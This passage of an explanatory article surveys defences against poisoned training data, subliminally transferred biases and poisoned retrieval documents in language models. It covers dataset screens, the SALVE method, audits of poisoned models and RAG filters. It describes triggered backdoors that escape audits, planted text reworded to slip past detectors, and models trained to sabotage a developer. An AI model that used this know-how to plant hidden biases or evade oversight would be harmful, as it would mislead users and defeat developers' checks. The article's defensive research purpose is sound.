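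Draganov and colleagues tried five further defences on GPT-4.1 mini. Four of them search for groups of samples with unusual embeddings. With these defences, the student still named the target in 30% to 82% of its answers. The fifth was a classifier trained on poisoned samples for the same four targets. It identified the right class (clean or one of the four targets) 40% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Removing the samples it flagged eliminated the preference for Stalin, whose samples it recognised best, but the student still named the other targets 34% to 56% of the time.

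### Why single samples reveal so little

A bias can be spread so thinly over a dataset that no single answer is bad, so filtering out a teacher model's bad answers may not remove it. Developers commonly combine distillation with filtering, as Anthropic notes, on the assumption that this removes the teacher's faults.

Suppose a score measures how far each answer leans towards Reagan. Clean answers average 0 and poisoned ones average 0.1, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. A threshold that flags 5% of clean answers will flag only about 6% of poisoned ones. Changing the threshold barely helps, because the two groups overlap almost completely. Averaging many answers reveals the lean because the random variation partly cancels, which is also why tiny differences add up in training. With 100 answers per dataset, the gap between the poisoned and clean averages is one standard deviation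 of the average, which could easily occur by chance, but with 10,000 answers it is ten standard deviations, which would almost never occur by chance.

This explains why reading each sample more carefully is unlikely to solve the problem. Draganov and colleagues' word filter compares the whole dataset with a reference, but then has to pick out individual samples to delete. Averaging a score over the whole dataset avoids that step, but shows only that the dataset leans towards Reagan, so the developer may have to discard all of it. The developer also has to know which score to average.

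Draganov and colleagues observe that adding trusted data can weaken a hidden preference. However, this takes a lot of data that the developer has reason to trust. It is also risky if the preference has a trigger, because Clarke and colleagues found that clean data can strengthen a weak backdoor.

### Screening a dataset for a suspected bias

Cho and colleagues built a screen that averages over a dataset in this way. They use a sentence expressing a suspected bias, such as "Muslims are inherently violent and dangerous", as a system prompt and measure how much it raises the log-probability of each reply, as the log-linear score does for pairs of replies. Because almost any added sentence changes the probabilities somewhat, they repeat the calculation with 20 neutral sentences of the same form, such as one about volcanoes. The screen flags the dataset if the average for the suspected bias is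 more than three standard deviations above the average for the neutral sentences.

It flagged 15 of 24 biased datasets and none of 12 neutral ones. With so few neutral datasets, the true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 22%. The detection rate varied greatly between stereotypes:

| Stereotype | Biased datasets flagged |
|---|---|
| Muslims are dangerous | 6 of 6 |
| Black people are athletic, not intelligent | 5 of 6 |
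| Poor people are lazy | 3 of 6 |
| Men are better leaders | 1 of 6 |

Cho and colleagues say that the screen works best for the biases that transfer most strongly. This fits the result for Muslims but not the one for leadership. The screen missed the leadership stereotype in five of six datasets, although that stereotype raised students' bias scores by 13.5 points, averaged over stories and code, more than the stereotypes about poverty (10.7) or race (9.5). Developers therefore can't assume that a bias the screen misses is harmless.

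The screen also requires a good guess about the bias. The team calculates that each test has a less than 0.5% chance of a false alarm, so someone who tested 1,000 possible biases on a clean dataset could expect up to about five. The scoring model has to match the model that wrote the data, because a model from another family produced false alarms even on neutral data. A developer who downloads a dataset from a stranger may not know which model wrote it.

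### Recovering a description of the hidden trait

SALVE, a method from September 2026, does not require a guess. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* introduces it with a simple observation. Ordinary fine-tuning keeps the system prompt fixed and adjusts the model's weights to fit the data. SALVE keeps the weights fixed and searches for the system prompt that fits the data best. If a teacher with system prompt *s*\* wrote the replies, the expected loss for any other prompt *s* is

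loss(*s*) = constant + average over requests *x* of KL[*P*(reply | *x*, *s*\*) ‖ *P*(reply | *x*, *s*)]

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is never negative, and it is zero for the teacher's own prompt, so no other prompt can do better. In theory, one can identify the instruction to love cats from a list of numbers written by a teacher prompted to love them, but the proof assumes unlimited, unfiltered data.

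There are too many possible prompts to try them all, so SALVE first trains a "soft prompt", 128 vectors that take the place of words and that gradient descent can adjust. It then asks the model to write out its system prompt in plain language. Because a single reply may be generic or wrong, SALVE builds the description sentence by sentence, generating many candidates for each sentence and keeping the ones that best predict the training data.

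The researchers tested SALVE on number lists from Qwen teacher models told to love cats, dogs, eagles or owls. SALVE identified the right animal in 18 of 20 runs. An earlier method that also puts a soft prompt into words identified it in 17, and seven methods that search for text in other ways never did. When the researchers used SALVE's descriptions as system prompts, the model named the animal 88% of the time, compared with 98% with the original prompts and 5% with Qwen's default system prompt.

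SALVE also recovered the animal from data that did not change the student. The two Llama 3 models barely acquired the preferences in ordinary training, although their datasets contained them. Adding 16 random tokens to the student's system prompt, or training only the table that converts tokens into vectors, made the preferences appear. A dataset that seems safe with one training method may therefore be unsafe with another.

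In a more realistic test, the team selected 25,000 pairs from an ordinary preference dataset to make models either flattering or malicious. For almost all of the five student models, at least one of three runs produced a description from which another model could identify the trait. Runs with randomly selected pairs almost always produced generic descriptions. The result is encouraging because four of the students were not the model that had selected the pairs.

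However, the descriptions can include invented details. For example, one that correctly captured the flattery also mentioned being judgmental about carbs. A single description may reflect only the strongest tendency in a dataset, so a slight commercial bias could go unnoticed beside a marked change in tone. The main tests used data built to carry a hidden trait, and none involved a political or commercial bias.

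### Audits of finished models

If poison gets through, a developer can still look for its effects in the trained model. Draganov and colleagues audited students with a hidden liking for Reagan in three ways. First, they used Petri, an automated tool in which one model questions the student and another grades the conversation. Second, they wrote the start of a reply, such as "My loyalty is to", and had the student finish it. Third, they asked the student questions, such as what its favourite thing was, and had GPT-5 judge whether something was wrong.

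With its default instructions, Petri barely distinguished the poisoned models from a clean one, scoring the poisoned models between 6.2 and 7.8 out of 10 for needing attention and the clean model 6.4. Direct questions worked better. GPT-5 reported a problem in every test of the four poisoned models and in 30% of tests of the clean one. But it correctly identified the problem as a steered preference in at most 60% of tests for any poisoned model, and never for one of them. The clean model was a version of Gemma-3, so for poisoned models that were not, some of the difference may come from the model rather than the poison.

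The audits did much worse when the preference had a trigger. These students favoured Catholicism only when a question alluded to Reagan.

| Student | Problem reported, no trigger needed | Problem reported, trigger needed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 20% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 100% | 10% |
| Gemma-3 | 100% | 80% |
| OLMo-2 | 100% | 0% |
| Clean Gemma-3 | 30% | 10% |

Even for Gemma-3, the direct questions never led GPT-5 to identify a backdoor or mention Reagan or Catholicism. Nobody had asked about Reagan, so there was little reason for the preference to appear.

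Audits can work well when a model does not hide its misbehaviour. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's auditing methods on three models trained to sabotage the company but not to hide it, and on two harmless models. A person working with an automated auditing agent identified all three sabotaging models and flagged neither harmless one. Five models are too few to estimate a reliable success rate, and sabotage is easier to notice than a mild preference for a politician.

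An auditor with access to the model's internal workings may not need to ask the right question to find a bias. Chaudhari and colleagues found that "Gibble" was often among the 64 most likely next tokens when a poisoned model wrote a reply, and never when a clean one did. An auditor who compared the two models' probabilities could notice the name even when the reply did not include it. Draganov and colleagues recommend comparing a model's activations before and after fine-tuning, but they did not test this. A bias towards certain answer letters left an internal trace in Phi-3-medium, which gives some reason to think the comparison could work.

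Developers can also check each answer before the user sees it. Alber and colleagues' medical filter does this, and it could catch about 90% of the harmful content, according to *Don't Trust Doctor LLM*. This suits medicine because experts have recorded many of the relevant facts in a form that software can check. No such record exists for judging whether a summary is too favourable to a government or whether a shop deserves a recommendation.

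### Tests of the teacher before distillation

A company that plans to distil a model can test it first. If a share *q* of the test prompts can bring out the bias, and the teacher gives a biased reply to a share *r* of those, the chance of seeing at least one biased reply in *n* prompts is

*P*(at least one) = 1 − (1 − *q* × *r*)ⁿ

The targeted Gibble teacher advertised in 69.4% of its review summaries, so a tester who read five summaries would see the advertisement 99.7% of the time. But if only one test prompt in 1,000 were for a review summary, a tester who used 500 prompts would see it 29% of the time. The test prompts should therefore resemble the ones the company will use for distillation.

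A low rate of biased replies in the teacher does not rule out a high rate in its student. On unseen tasks, one of Chaudhari and colleagues' teachers advertised in 1.6% of replies and its student in 46.8%. A tester who gave that teacher a hundred prompts would have an 80% chance of seeing at least one advertisement, but might dismiss a single odd recommendation as a mistake. If the brand were real, the tester would also have to compare the rate with that of other models.

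### Checks on retrieved documents

Defences for retrieval have to work within seconds, but unlike training filters they need to examine only the few passages that could affect an answer. Some look for suspicious features in the text. *Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Edemacu, Shashidhar and colleagues, 2025) reports that such filters brought performance close to that of the original system under the PoisonedRAG attack. *RAGSentinel* (2026) points out that relying on the text alone is a weakness, because the attacker writes it and can make it as fluent and plausible as any other.

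Other defences compare the passages with each other. *GuardRAG* (2026) describes a system that retrieves extra documents, removes duplicates, groups the rest by meaning and discards groups that look coordinated. The system reduced the success of several attacks without extra calls to a language model. It is less reliable when only a few planted documents are retrieved, because they may not form a recognisable group. It can also discard honest documents that agree closely, such as 40 customer reviews complaining that the same drinking glass breaks.

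*TRIS* (Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues, 2026) combines three checks: grouping passages with a different embedding model from the retriever's, looking for the typical structure of planted text, and having a language model test whether the passages are consistent. When an attacker reworded the planted text to evade the structural check, adding the consistency check cut the attack's success rate from 32% to 15%. The consistency check also raised accuracy on clean questions by 18 points, but it added 16 to 19 seconds to each answer, which most people would find too long for a shopping question.

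A system can also require agreement between several sources. RobustRAG, as *Cordon-MAS* (2026) describes it, divides the retrieved passages into groups, answers the question separately from each group and combines the answers. With five passages in five groups, one planted passage can change only one of the five answers. In Zou and colleagues' experiments, where the model read all five passages together, one planted passage was enough to change the answer about half the time. *Cordon-MAS* itself first converts passages into structured claims, so that no later step acts on the attacker's wording.

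Agreement between sources is useful only if they are independent. A system that counted each Pravda site as a separate source would be easy to mislead. Ranking sources by reputation helps, but it can't fill a data void. A chatbot that required two established sources would not have called Thomas Germain a champion hot-dog eater, but it would also have withheld many true answers about small towns and obscure illnesses.

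Removing a planted document from the store stops it from affecting any later answer, but someone has to identify it first. These defences were mostly built for questions with a right answer. Accurate but one-sided passages like Wu and Saxena's may be fluent and consistent enough to pass them.

### Provenance and legal requirements

A provenance record lists the source of each piece of data, who supplied it and which model, if any, wrote it. Both Draganov and colleagues and Cho and colleagues recommend such records, although neither team tested them. If developers discover one planted advertisement, they can use the record to find and remove everything else from the same contractor. The record can also identify the teacher model, which developers must know to use Cho and colleagues' screen. But it doesn't show whether the text is slanted. For example, most of the pages on which Waight and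 colleagues found official Chinese wording came from sites whose names gave little sign of it.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, which it updated in 2025. It classifies attacks by the stage at which they occur and by the attacker's goals, access and knowledge, and discusses possible defences and their limits. For data downloaded from the web, it recommends that publishers issue cryptographic hashes, short codes that change if the content does. Checking these hashes would defeat the attack that Carlini and colleagues estimated would cost 60 dollars, which relies on changing a page after the curators have approved it, but would not help if the page was already poisoned when they approved it. The taxonomy is guidance that companies have no legal duty to follow.

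Article 15 of the EU's AI Act is binding, but it applies only to systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants. These must have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, including, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks on the training data or on pre-trained components. The article doesn't specify a detection rate or a method. The duty would cover a recruiter's model that rejected Stanford graduates because of poisoned samples, but normally not a general chatbot that recommended Gibble. For systems that keep learning after release, developers must also reduce the risk that biased outputs become inputs for later use, whether or not anyone planted the bias.
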